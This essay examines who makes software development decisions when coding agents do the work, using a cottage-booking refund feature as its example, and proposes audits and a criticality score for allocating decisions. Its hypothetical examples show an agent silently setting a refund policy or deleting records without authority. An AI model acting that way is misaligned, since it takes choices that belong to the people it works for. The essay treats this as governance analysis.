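# Who decides what software gets built when AI makes the development decisions

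## The decisions in making software and who used to take them

Software development means deciding what a program should do, building it, and keeping it useful once people depend on it. People used to take nearly all the decisions involved, a few in long meetings and many more while writing code, when they kept the first thing that worked. Coding agents now take some of these decisions. They are AI systems, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, that plan and carry out software work themselves by reading files, writing code, running commands and reacting to the results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey, a yearly poll of programmers, 31% of developers said they used agents, and that a smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the figure at 59%.

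Any decision at work involves decision authority and answerability, which different people can hold. Decision authority is the recognised right to make a choice, as distinct from proposing it or carrying it out. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for the choice and bear its consequences. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) uses the term "agency allocation" for who holds the authority and who answers for the reasons at each stage of a task. Before AI agents were used, this allocation roughly followed the stages of the work.

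### From the first request to retirement

The work starts with requirements, which set out what the software must do, for whom, and within what limits. The people who want the software are supposed to decide these. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on accepted practice in software engineering, lists among them the clients who pay, the customers who decide whether to put the product into service, the users and the regulators. They are the experts on policy, while engineers are the experts on technology. A requirement is a matter of policy or process if someone would still have to specify it for a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. A rule that a bank balance may never go below zero is one example. Every other requirement is a constraint on the technology.

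One requirement generally leads to many design decisions, each design decision leads to many decisions in the code, and each of those can lead to several more about tests. Requirements also tend to have gaps, or wording that can be read in several ways when only one is right. Whoever works from the requirements has to fill in what is missing or unclear, and until a few years ago that was a person.

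An architectural decision is a choice about a system's structure or main technologies that is hard to change later, such as which database to use. Software architects traditionally make these decisions, although the line between architecture and ordinary design is blurry. The IEEE Computer Society repeats an old saying that architecture is whatever can't be trusted to designers. Careful architects keep decision records, which are short, dated notes of each architectural decision, the reasons for it and the alternatives they rejected. Without these records, a successor may well choose an option that someone rejected years ago for reasons everyone has since forgotten. The teams who build the parts then receive the architect's choice as a requirement.

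Programmers make the remaining decisions while they write the code, such as which files to change, what to name things and what to do when a network connection drops. Most of these are execution decisions, which are about how to do something, rather than planning decisions, which are about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. A colleague then reviews the pull request, a proposed set of changes to the main code, and decides whether to accept it.

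Engineers distinguish deployment (installing a version on the servers) from release (making a feature available to customers, perhaps to 5% of them at first). Once the software is deployed, release is a business decision. Engineers rehearse a rollback, a return to the last working version, before the new one goes out. In firms with formal change management, someone also has to assess and approve each change.

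Most of the earlier decisions come up again once maintenance begins. Studies over the years have estimated that more than 80% of maintenance goes into enhancing and adapting software rather than repairing faults. Maintainers decide how to make the changes, managers decide which ones to pay for, and eventually someone decides to switch the system off. A defect is a difference between what the code does and what its makers intended. Maintainers can learn what the code does by running it, but the intention is harder to discover because many of them never met the original programmers.

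### Who had the final say in practice

Real teams often don't have a clear owner for every decision. Scrum, a common way of organising software teams, has no architect role. The *Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) gives one person, the Product Owner, authority over what the team should build and in what order, and leaves how to build it to the developers alone. The team also works to a Definition of Done, a written standard that work must meet before release. A Product Owner may delegate tasks but stays accountable for them.

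Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026), in *Hidden or Formal Architects*, asked 54 practitioners from different companies who makes the architectural decisions in their teams and who has the final say, and then interviewed seven of them. Only 16 of the 54 teams had a formal architect, yet 21 respondents said that an architect frequently or always takes part in these decisions. The researchers infer that some people do the job without the title, and the interviews support this. One interviewee described taking on the architect's role during system design and then going back to being a regular developer. Teams usually discussed a decision together, and then a technical lead, a senior developer or a specialist settled it.

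Participation in architectural decisions varied with experience. Among juniors, with one to three years in the job, 26% never took part and 30% did so frequently or always. Everyone with four to ten years' experience reported some involvement. People with more than ten years held the final say more often than they took part in the decisions, and one interviewee said they have mainly a "representative function". In larger companies, enterprise architects made the strategic choices before passing them down to teams.

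The 2026 questionnaire had a small, mostly Polish and European sample, recruited at two career fairs in Warsaw and on social media. An earlier survey by Demir and colleagues found only 5 of 101 practitioners without an architect on their projects, but it recruited from software-architecture communities, where projects with architects are likely to be overrepresented. The true share of practitioners without an architect probably lies between the two surveys' figures. It also depends on team size, and in teams of more than 20, every respondent to the 2026 questionnaire thought an architect necessary. *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016) also describes companies with no designated architects, where software engineers made these decisions, though it interviewed only people who had that responsibility.

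Authority over software structure often rests on experience and colleagues' trust, and isn't written in a job description. This matters for governing agents because if no document names the person who used to make a decision, nobody will be notified when an agent starts making it.

### What a coding agent does with a request

A programmer using a chatbot decides what to do with the text it returns, while a programmer using an agent mostly reviews, approves or rejects what it has done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, three phases that blend into one another. The company's *Agent loop* describes the underlying mechanism. The model evaluates the prompt and either gives a final answer or calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result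 to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a like button. Claude reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. The person who asked may never have thought about whether users can take back a like or whether strangers can see the count, but the code has to behave one way or the other. Claude stops when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. Deciding what counts as done is part of planning, and a Scrum team writes its definition down in advance. Here Claude decides unless somebody has supplied a standard.

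An organisation can direct and check a model's work through the harness, which is everything it puts around the model: instructions, tools, permissions, tests and logs. A context file, a text file in the project with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions. In a permission prompt, the agent asks a person to approve an action before taking it. This lets the person stop commands that code review would miss, such as one that deletes data or exposes a password but leaves no trace in the finished code. Still, most small choices never reach a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, describes practitioners stating goals in ordinary language and leaving the agent to choose and carry out the specific actions.

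The range of those choices has grown quickly. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth from 2022, when tools completed single lines and had almost no effect on a system's structure. By 2024 tools were editing several files at once, which indirectly set the boundaries between a program's parts. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for describing what you want, accepting every change unread and pasting any error message back in. He thought it was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Agents that could set up a whole project from one request appeared the same year. More recently, coordinated agents have split jobs among sub-agents, and how they divide a job shapes the resulting system.

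At each step the person sees less of the individual choice. The tool presents first a line of code, then a long list of edits, then a working application. Konrad and colleagues argue that an agent's architectural decisions differ from a team's because they arrive together, within seconds, and with no recorded reasons. Their position paper, based on a survey of tools and a small demonstration, shows what agents can decide but not how often they do so.

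### A refund request and the decisions inside it

Suppose a firm that rents out holiday cottages asks an agent to "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund". This normal request leaves at least thirteen decisions open.

| Decision | Two possible answers | Who would usually have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund deadline | 24 hours before arrival, or 14 days | Business owner |
| Partial refunds | The full price, or the price minus a fee | Business owner and finance |
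| Form of refund | Money back to the card, or credit for another stay | Business owner, with legal advice |
| Existing bookings | The rule covers them, or only new bookings | Business owner, with legal advice |
| Override | Any support worker may waive the deadline, or only a manager | Head of customer support |
| Resale | The dates go back on sale at once, or after the refund clears | Product manager |
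| Payment library | The payment provider's own, or one that works with several providers | Technical lead or architect |
| Booking record | Mark it as cancelled, or delete it | Senior developer |
| Payment service fails | Keep the booking until the money moves, or cancel now and retry the refund later | Developer, ideally after asking the product manager |
| Repeated clicks | Block the second refund in the firm's own code, or rely on the payment provider to do it | Developer |
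| Logging | Customer's name and reason, or only a booking number | Developer and whoever handles privacy |
| Proof that it works | Tests with simulated payments, or a trial with real money as well | Developer and reviewer |
| Launch | Everyone at once, or 5% of customers first | Product manager and operations |

Some of these decisions are easy to classify by imagining a perfect computer. The software would still need a refund deadline, but the choice of payment library would not matter. The failure of the payment service is harder to classify. Whoever writes the code to handle it decides whether the customer or the firm bears the loss, though the problem looks technical because perfect machines never fail and a developer could deal with it in a few lines. If the software cancels the booking first and retries the refund later, the customer may spend days with neither cottage nor money. If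 it waits for the refund to go through before cancelling, the firm cannot resell the dates in the meantime. Deleting the booking record is also a small edit, but it may destroy evidence needed in a later dispute. The criticality of a decision, meaning how much it matters given its uncertainty and how hard it would be to change later, has little to do with how much code it takes.

### Delegation and loss

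Scholars define professional agency broadly. Feng and colleagues quote a definition that covers how people influence, make choices and take stances on their work and professional identities. Governing a software project requires a narrower definition that can be checked. Here, human agency means people's power to choose among alternatives in making software, with enough understanding to choose and the ability to reverse the choice. This definition gives three tests, which can be applied to the refund deadline.

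Someone has a real choice about the deadline if the agent asks whether it should be 24 hours or 14 days and waits for an answer. A business owner who approves a 600-line change in which the number 24 appears once has hardly chosen the deadline.

An observer can't easily tell whether the person making a decision understands it. A manager can pick between two options on a screen without knowing how they would differ for a customer. Repeated choices like this build up cognitive debt, which is the loss of human understanding of a system that comes from accepting work nobody has thought through.

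A decision can become harder to reverse over time. Before launch, replacing 24 hours with 14 days takes a moment. After launch, customers hold bookings under the old terms, and the firm will not easily recover refunds it has paid. Developers seem to care about this test in particular. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The 203 respondents were not a representative sample.

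A person delegates a choice when they hand it over knowingly and can take it back. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who gave agents the implementation and much of its technical review. She still controlled what entered production and which lessons became a lasting part of the project's instructions, and she kept production data out of the agents' reach. She didn't need to reconstruct every decision in the code, but she did need to know what each review mechanism covered and what conclusions its findings could support. This single case shows that a person can hand over most decisions and keep the consequential ones, which is roughly what people mean when they argue that developers are moving up to more important work.

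Control is lost when nobody knew there was a choice. For example, an agent sets a 24-hour deadline, the tests pass, and the business owner learns of the deadline from an angry customer. People who think we are losing control have this kind of case in mind. Many cases fall between loss and deliberate delegation. Someone who tells an agent to decide everything has chosen to delegate without knowing which decisions they are handing over. That is fine for a weekend project, where deleting the whole thing reverses every choice, but not for refunds. Even a firm that sets limits deliberately may struggle to find them later. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) defines this boundary as the decisions about what a system may do by itself, under whose oversight, and how control returns to people. It finds that current practice buries these decisions in prompts,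 tool definitions and runtime settings.

Human programmers have always filled gaps silently too. Many refund deadlines must have begun as a number that a developer simply typed in. By the first test, the business owner had no more choice then than now, so agents did not introduce this kind of loss. But the developer knew that the number was a guess, and a colleague could ask about it later.

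## Measuring who makes the decisions now

The most direct attempt to measure who makes these decisions is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. All the sessions were interactive, meaning that a person typed a request, Claude worked on it, and the person replied. In 56% of sessions, the work was writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for data analysis or prose, so the study's averages include some work other than software development.

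### How Anthropic attributed decisions

Anthropic used a language model instead of human readers to analyze 400,000 transcripts. The model worked as a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. For each session, it listed every meaningful decision, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. These labels gave the user's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

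Suppose the owner of the cottage firm had told Claude to refund the card, set the deadline at 14 days and cover existing bookings, and Claude had decided on its own who could override the deadline. The owner would have made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. If Claude also made four of the five execution decisions, which concern files, code and commands, the owner's share of those would be 20%.

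These invented numbers are close to the real averages. Users made about 70% of planning decisions and about 20% of execution decisions.

Anthropic also counted Claude's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's prompt and the actions Claude took in response. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It averaged about 8 per turn in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

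A long run of actions doesn't necessarily mean that the user has left the decisions to Claude. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt in sessions where the user seemed to be an expert at the task, compared with 5 where the user seemed to be a novice. A user can make many choices in a detailed instruction that still takes a lot of work to carry out. A manager who sees only a log of long unattended runs can't tell whether the instructions were detailed or vague.

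### What the count misses

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the finding that people still do most of the planning is convenient for a company that sells coding agents. The finding could still be right, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the transcripts are private.

The classifier is a bigger worry, because its judgments about who made a decision are hard to check. Anthropic compared some of the classifications with automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Logs can confirm the type of task because they record whether lines changed, but they don't record whose idea a refund deadline was. The company reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, but they could still disagree on many, and both models could make the same mistakes. Human labels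 may not settle the matter either, since the company thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

Silent defaults are probably the hardest decisions for the classifier to count. If Claude typed 24 into a file and neither party mentioned it, the classifier has to detect that there was a choice at all. Most of the decisions it misses this way would be Claude's, so the user's share would look too high.

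Anthropic's scheme has no category for a shared decision, and attributing every decision to one side also causes trouble. If Claude proposes 14 days and the user types "fine", it is unclear who decided. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), which analysed interviews with 22 people about their conversations with a humanlike chatbot, allowed for a hybrid category. Its coders credited the AI alone when a participant merely acknowledged a suggestion, and added human execution when the participant acted on it.

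The study excludes non-interactive use, in which a script or a schedule can start the agent with nobody there to answer its questions. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and people probably make fewer of the decisions in it. The study also misses work that people do without an agent. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Leaving out those tasks makes people's share of all decisions look too low, while leaving out non-interactive use probably makes it look too high. These data don't show which effect is larger.

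### Why equal counting misleads

The averages also treat every decision as equally important. Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, and the user makes the average share of each. The user then makes 7 planning and 6 execution decisions, or 13 of 40. If one decision has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, the user's weighted share is 54% when the user made the heavier decision and 22% otherwise.

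| Case | User's weight | Total weight | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions count equally | 13 | 40 | 32.5% |
| One of the agent's decisions has a weight of 20 | 13 | 59 | 22% |
| One of the user's decisions has a weight of 20 | 32 | 59 | 54% |

Every row describes the same actions in the same session. A weight of 20 isn't excessive, since deleting booking records surely matters more than naming 20 variables. The reassuring figure for planning is just as sensitive to the weighting. If the heavily weighted decision is one of the three planning decisions that the agent made, the user's share of planning drops from 70% to 24% (7 of 29).

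Results also depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. If it had merged the 30 execution decisions into 15, the user would have made 10 of 25 decisions, or 40%. A firm that compares two teams by this percentage may only be comparing how the classifier divided their work.

### Whether people decide "what" and agents decide "how"

Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a similar division, with people stating outcomes, constraints and acceptance standards while agents write, test and repair the code. The paper interprets talks, essays and posts by prominent researchers and engineers alongside published research, so it is better evidence of how influential people see the change than of how often it happens.

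The division appeals to people who think developers are moving up to more important decisions. If it holds, people still make the high-level decisions and have handed off writing the code. Anthropic's finding that people in other occupations succeed at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers fits this view.

Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions by Anthropic's own count, so the claim is not literally true. The classifier's sorting is also debatable, because it labels the choice of programming language as execution. A language is hard to replace, and many teams would call choosing one an architectural decision.

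An older objection would apply even if users made every planning decision. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that specifying a program and building it have to proceed together, against the view that a team should finish the specification first.

The available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, a stack is a pile of data from which a program always takes the most recently added item. A programmer who builds the stack as an array, a block of memory, may impose a fixed limit on its depth that nobody asked for. A linked list, in which each item points to the next, avoids that limit.

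The other reason is that building something can suggest additions to its specification. If a programmer builds an editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine that happens to handle wild cards, wild cards may well become part of the editor's specification.

Something similar could happen to the cottage firm. Suppose the agent picks a payment library that can refund a card only within 180 days of the charge. A family that paid in October for a cottage in July may no longer be able to get its money back on the card. A choice that seemed to be only about "how" to build the software would have given the firm a new refund policy that nobody discussed.

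Berry and Wing (1984) give another reason to doubt a clean division. They compared two successful methods, one that starts with a written specification and one that starts with a prototype, each followed by implementation. They observed that in both methods the implementation is the second time someone thinks carefully about the problem, and suggested that this might matter more than anything else about the methods. When an agent does the implementing, no person thinks through the problem a second time unless someone arranges it.

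Many developers still revise what they want as they see what they get. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and instead refined their requests over the session. This intertwining of specifying and building keeps people involved, because they see choices in the agent's work that they hadn't thought of. But the same developers also handed some of the comprehension and checking to the agent, and a person who isn't checking will miss some of those choices.

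### Whether an agent is like a compiler

A sceptic could reply that programmers have handed decisions to a tool before. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. It decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage and in what order to carry out the instructions, choices that programmers once made by hand. Hardly anyone thinks that programmers lost control of their software as a result. They gained time for larger problems, and on this view agents are the next step.

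In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi (2026) describes agents as the latest in a long line of tools that includes high-level languages, but argues that they differ in kind from the earlier ones because they can write, review and change software with limited human intervention. This doesn't quite answer the sceptic, because a compiler also writes instructions that almost nobody reads.

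Unlike an agent, a compiler starts from a precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that refuses a refund when fewer than 24 hours remain before arrival. The compiler may produce any instructions that follow this rule, and if they break it, the compiler has a bug. A request to "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund" leaves the deadline open, so an agent that picks one is deciding what the program does. A 24-hour deadline and a 14-day deadline both satisfy the request, and nobody can show from the request alone that the agent chose wrongly.

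This is also why programmers can usually ignore compiled code. Their source code remains the full statement of what they want, and they can edit it and compile it again. People who work through an agent tend to keep the generated code but not the conversation, so the only full statement of how the program behaves is code they may never have read.

The contrast between compilers and agents has exceptions. The C programming language leaves the results of some operations undefined, and compilers have used that freedom to make changes that surprised programmers, such as removing a safety check. Conversely, an agent that renames a function throughout a project has an exact instruction to follow and existing behaviour to preserve, so its job is close to a compiler's. The comparison depends more on the request than on the tool. A precise specification and good tests leave the agent less to interpret,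 but somebody has to make the decisions that go into them.

### Figures from Google and OpenAI

Companies that report on their own use of agents mostly measure things other than decisions, such as the share of code that AI writes. At Google, that share of new code had risen to 75% from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two figures may cover different groups of engineers, but they are compatible, because AI can write most of the code while people steer or contribute to most of the changes.

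The 88% is only weak evidence that people are in control, because it counts whole changes, and one change can contain dozens of decisions. A change might count toward the 88% even if a person steered one of those decisions and never noticed the rest. The other 12% or so apparently needed no human steering or contribution, and an auditor would want to know what was in them.

It may also soon be out of date. DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), found that AI was not significantly accelerating AI research from end to end, and that people remained involved even as some components became automated. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by the end of November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was attributing the recent leap in the company's models to AI's help in building its successors. He added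 that Google would keep human oversight of the process.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish a task on their own. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. If the division of decisions between people and agents varies as much, one company's average will be a poor guide to what agents decide at another.

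### An audit of merged changes

An organisation that does its own count should start from changes that have reached the main code, because much of what happens in a session never gets that far. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 command-line sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits (the saved versions of a project).

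The sample should be random and include unattended runs, which Anthropic left out. It should also include some changes that people wrote without an agent, because otherwise the auditors could blame agents for silent choices that developers were already making. The auditors can add more changes from risky areas such as payments, as long as they count those separately.

A random sample of fifty changes will give a rough estimate. If half of them contain a serious decision that nobody with the authority made, the true proportion is probably between 36% and 64%. If none do, it could still be as high as 6%.

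For each change, two people should separately list the decisions and then compare their lists. They will need the original request, the agent's transcript and the diff, which is the line-by-line record of edits. The diff alone is not enough. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns that people may overlook the moral side of a choice when an agent picks a default and the diff shows only code. For each rule in the code, it helps to ask whether a competent colleague might have written a different one, and whether anyone outside the team would notice the difference.

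The auditors then record who proposed, chose and approved each decision, using separate columns because, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* also points out, someone can approve a pull request without controlling it. Each entry should have some evidence. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a model to read coding sessions for signs that users direct the agent or passively accept its output, and instructs the model to support every observation with a short verbatim quotation. The same rule would suit an audit, whether a person or a model writes the first draft. If the transcript contains no sign that the business owner chose 24 hours, the auditors should ask the owner before recording it as the agent's choice.

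Finally, someone who hasn't seen the names should weight the decisions by criticality. A scale of 1, 5 and 20 is enough to begin with. For the refund feature, part of the completed form might look like this:

| Decision | Proposed by | Chosen by | Approved by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund deadline of 24 hours | Agent | Agent | Developer, with the whole change | 20 |
| Money back to the card | Business owner | Business owner | Business owner | 5 |
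| New bookings only | Developer | Business owner | Business owner | 5 |
| The payment provider's own library | Agent | Technical lead | Technical lead | 5 |
| Mark the booking as cancelled | Developer | Developer | Second developer | 5 |
| Cancel now and retry a failed refund later | Agent | Agent | Developer, with the whole change | 5 |
| Names of the new functions | Agent | Agent | Developer, with the whole change | 1 |

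People chose four of these seven decisions (57%), or 20 of 46 by weight (43%). The percentages can show a trend if the same people repeat the audit with the same scale, but the firm should act on the first row. The business owner had the authority to set the deadline but never saw it, and the developer who approved it probably thought they were approving code.

Old transcripts can be hard to use as evidence of who made a decision. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 42% spanned more than 24 hours. Almost half the transcript data lay beyond a replay limit of 2 MiB (about two million characters), so an auditor with a shortened transcript could easily miss the moment someone made a choice. The records of 16 sessions contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys, which is a good reason to restrict who can read the transcripts.

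Recording decisions as people make them is easier than reconstructing them later. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a prototype that asks the programmer design questions, keeps the decisions in a list that the programmer can edit, and turns each one into tests of the agent's code. In a study with 14 programmers, this approach helped keep programmer and agent aligned throughout the design. A firm that kept such a list would have much less to reconstruct, though its auditors would still have to look for decisions the tool never asked about.

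## Choosing which decisions to delegate

Once an audit has shown who makes the decisions now, the organisation has to choose who should make them. People can't take them all back. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot feasibly inspect everything agents produce, and that requiring it would overload and tire them. The organisation therefore has to pick the decisions that deserve a person's attention.

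### Scales of automation and autonomy

One way to limit an agent is to assign it a level on a scale. The idea is much older than coding agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision, each on a range from fully manual to fully automatic.

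Under this model, an agent building the refund feature could read the booking code and work out the possible deadlines by itself, wait for the business owner to choose one, and then write the code without help. Three of the four functions would be highly automated, but the owner would still make the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues judge such an arrangement mainly by how well people perform in it. They also warn that automation changes people's work and can require new coordination, which here means the owner has to be available when the agent asks.

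A more recent scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels and describes the person's role instead of the machine's. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user.

| Person's role | How the work goes | What happens to the refund deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The owner sets 14 days, and a developer asks the agent to complete the line that checks it |
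| Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the person can take over at any time | The agent drafts a plan with 24 hours in it, and the developer changes this to 14 days |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks the owner what the deadline should be |
| Approver | The agent contacts the person only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent picks 24 hours and asks the owner to confirm |
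| Observer | The agent works alone, and the person can read its log or switch it off | The owner finds the 24 hours in the log |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult someone before each action, so a better model is not in itself a reason to choose a higher level. They think the operator role suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They are wary of the observer role except in a few cases, such as a closed test environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

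The names of the levels can cause confusion in a written policy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one on which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it. If the person is the consultant instead, the agent takes the initiative. A policy that allows agents to work "at consultant level" could therefore be read either way.

### Why one level for a whole project is too coarse

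No single level of human involvement suits both choosing the deadline and naming functions in the cottage firm's refund project. If people were approvers throughout, the agent would choose the deadline and somebody would probably approve it with little scrutiny. If they were operators, a developer would have to direct the agent even while it named functions.

Even one person may need to delegate different amounts for different tasks. *How one IBM architect actually uses AI coding tools day to day* describes the habits of Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM. For a new project, he agrees on a plan with the agent and then gives it almost complete freedom inside the project's folder. For a bug or a small feature, he watches each change and checks that the agent has reproduced the bug. For a large feature, he collects references first and works closely with the agent throughout. He always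 makes the commit himself, because that is when he takes ownership of what counts as done.

Setting a level of delegation for each task is an improvement, but decisions that matter have to be allocated individually. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes classifying every item of planned work, and illustrates this with an invented team of six. The team lets the agent write unit tests with only spot checks, has a person review all the code for new interfaces, and keeps AI out of the security review. One of the interfaces passes its tests and handles logins correctly but applies a business rule that contradicts the specification. The reviewer catches the error. The task was suitable for an agent, but it contained a decision the agent should not have made. The task "let customers cancel a booking and get a refund" also contains such a decision.

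### The criticality rule

van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, report a rule for doing this. They held a focus group in July 2026 at EuroPLoP, a European conference on reusable patterns in software design. Twenty-two people talked for 90 minutes, and 19 of them contributed actively. Eighteen filled in a questionnaire, of whom twelve worked in academia and six in industry, with a median of 14 years in software development and five in architecture.

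The group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, remain accountable and write the rules that agents work under. One participant's organisation has a short document of such rules, which no AI may edit and which human developers must also follow. However, another participant enthusiastically described involving Claude in an architectural decision. Claude confirmed that a component should become a separate service and, after a few exchanges, made the split.

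Participants also agreed that the amount of human oversight should depend on criticality, which one of them defined as the combination of uncertainty and cost of change. Nobody objected to this definition. The rule is simple enough to try, but this is fairly thin support for what the report calls a universal criterion. The participants came from a single conference community that thinks about architecture more than most programmers do, the organisers based their questions on three earlier interviews, and a lack of objections in a 90-minute discussion is not a test.

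The participants disagreed about accepting work they didn't fully understand, and never resolved it. Some would accept it if they could estimate that any damage would be limited. One added that people could stay responsible for a component without knowing how it worked inside, provided it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. Others insisted on understanding every decision. The criticality rule is closer to the more relaxed view, since it allows minor decisions to go unexamined. It also scores decisions one at a time, so it will miss the cognitive debt that builds up over hundreds of them.

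### Scoring the refund request

The focus group did not say how to measure or combine uncertainty and cost of change. A workable method is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores.

The firm starts by listing the decisions that a request leaves open. Someone who knows the business then scores uncertainty by estimating how likely a well-informed colleague would be to choose differently. If two people's scores differ widely, that is itself a sign of uncertainty, and the higher score is safer. An engineer scores the cost of change, which should include the cost of undoing what the software has already done, such as paying refunds by mistake. Both the uncertainty and cost scores should assume the worst option that the agent could reasonably pick.

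The product decides who gets the decision:

- **1 to 4: agent decides.** Nobody needs to hear about it.
- **5 to 9: agent decides and records.** The agent notes what it chose and what else it considered, in a place where people will look.
- **10 to 15: agent proposes, person chooses.** The agent stops and sets out at least two options with their consequences.
- **16 to 25: person decides.** A named person settles the matter before the agent starts.

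The top two bands differ because a proposal can narrow a person's thinking. A focus group participant described this as being blind to the parts of the solution space you haven't explored yourself. For example, a business owner asked to choose between 24 and 48 hours may never consider 14 days.

The scores below are illustrative, and a firm with different customers or contracts would score some of these decisions differently.

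| Decision | Uncertainty | Cost of change | Product | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund deadline | 4 | 5 | 20 | Person decides |
| What to do when the payment service fails | 4 | 3 | 12 | Agent proposes, person chooses |
| Payment library | 3 | 4 | 12 | Agent proposes, person chooses |
| Mark a cancelled booking or delete it | 2 | 5 | 10 | Agent proposes, person chooses |
| How to block a second refund after repeated clicks | 2 | 3 | 6 | Agent decides and records |
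| Names of the new functions | 1 | 1 | 1 | Agent decides |

Most developers would keep the booking record, so the uncertainty is low, but a deleted record is gone for good. If the firm starts keeping backups from which it can restore any booking for a year, the cost of change falls from 5 to 3, its product with uncertainty falls from 10 to 6, and the agent may now make the decision and record it. The firm can make a decision easier to reverse instead of having a person make it, and this may well be cheaper.

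Goodhart gives the agent more freedom when the problem is less defined, as in a brand-new project. This still fits the rule, because nobody depends on the project yet and he expects to rework the code piece by piece. The project might score 5 for uncertainty and 1 for cost of change, which multiply to 5. A fix to code that many other programs use might score 2 and 4, which multiply to 8, so it deserves closer attention even though the problem is clearer.

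### What the two scores leave out

Multiplying the scores can let the agent make an irreversible decision because the answer seems obvious. Such a decision scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the agent would get to make it, but people are sometimes wrong about what is obvious. The firm should therefore add a rule that if nobody can undo the result, the agent may propose the decision but not make it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email.

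They list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation. Verifiability and subjectivity help determine who should decide, while several others, such as duration and computing cost, matter little to that question. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. For example, a test can show whether a second click pays out twice. Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference. No test can show that 24 hours is the right deadline, because the answer depends on how the firm wants to treat its customers. A subjective decision that is hard to check should move up a band, and a decision with an easy and reliable test can move down.

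Bara also considers the agent's record on each type of task. An agent that has never done a type of task starts with the least freedom, however capable it is in general. This makes sense for execution decisions, where a good record shows skill. It makes less sense for the refund deadline, because an agent could guess the owner's preference correctly fifty times and still have no authority to set the policy.

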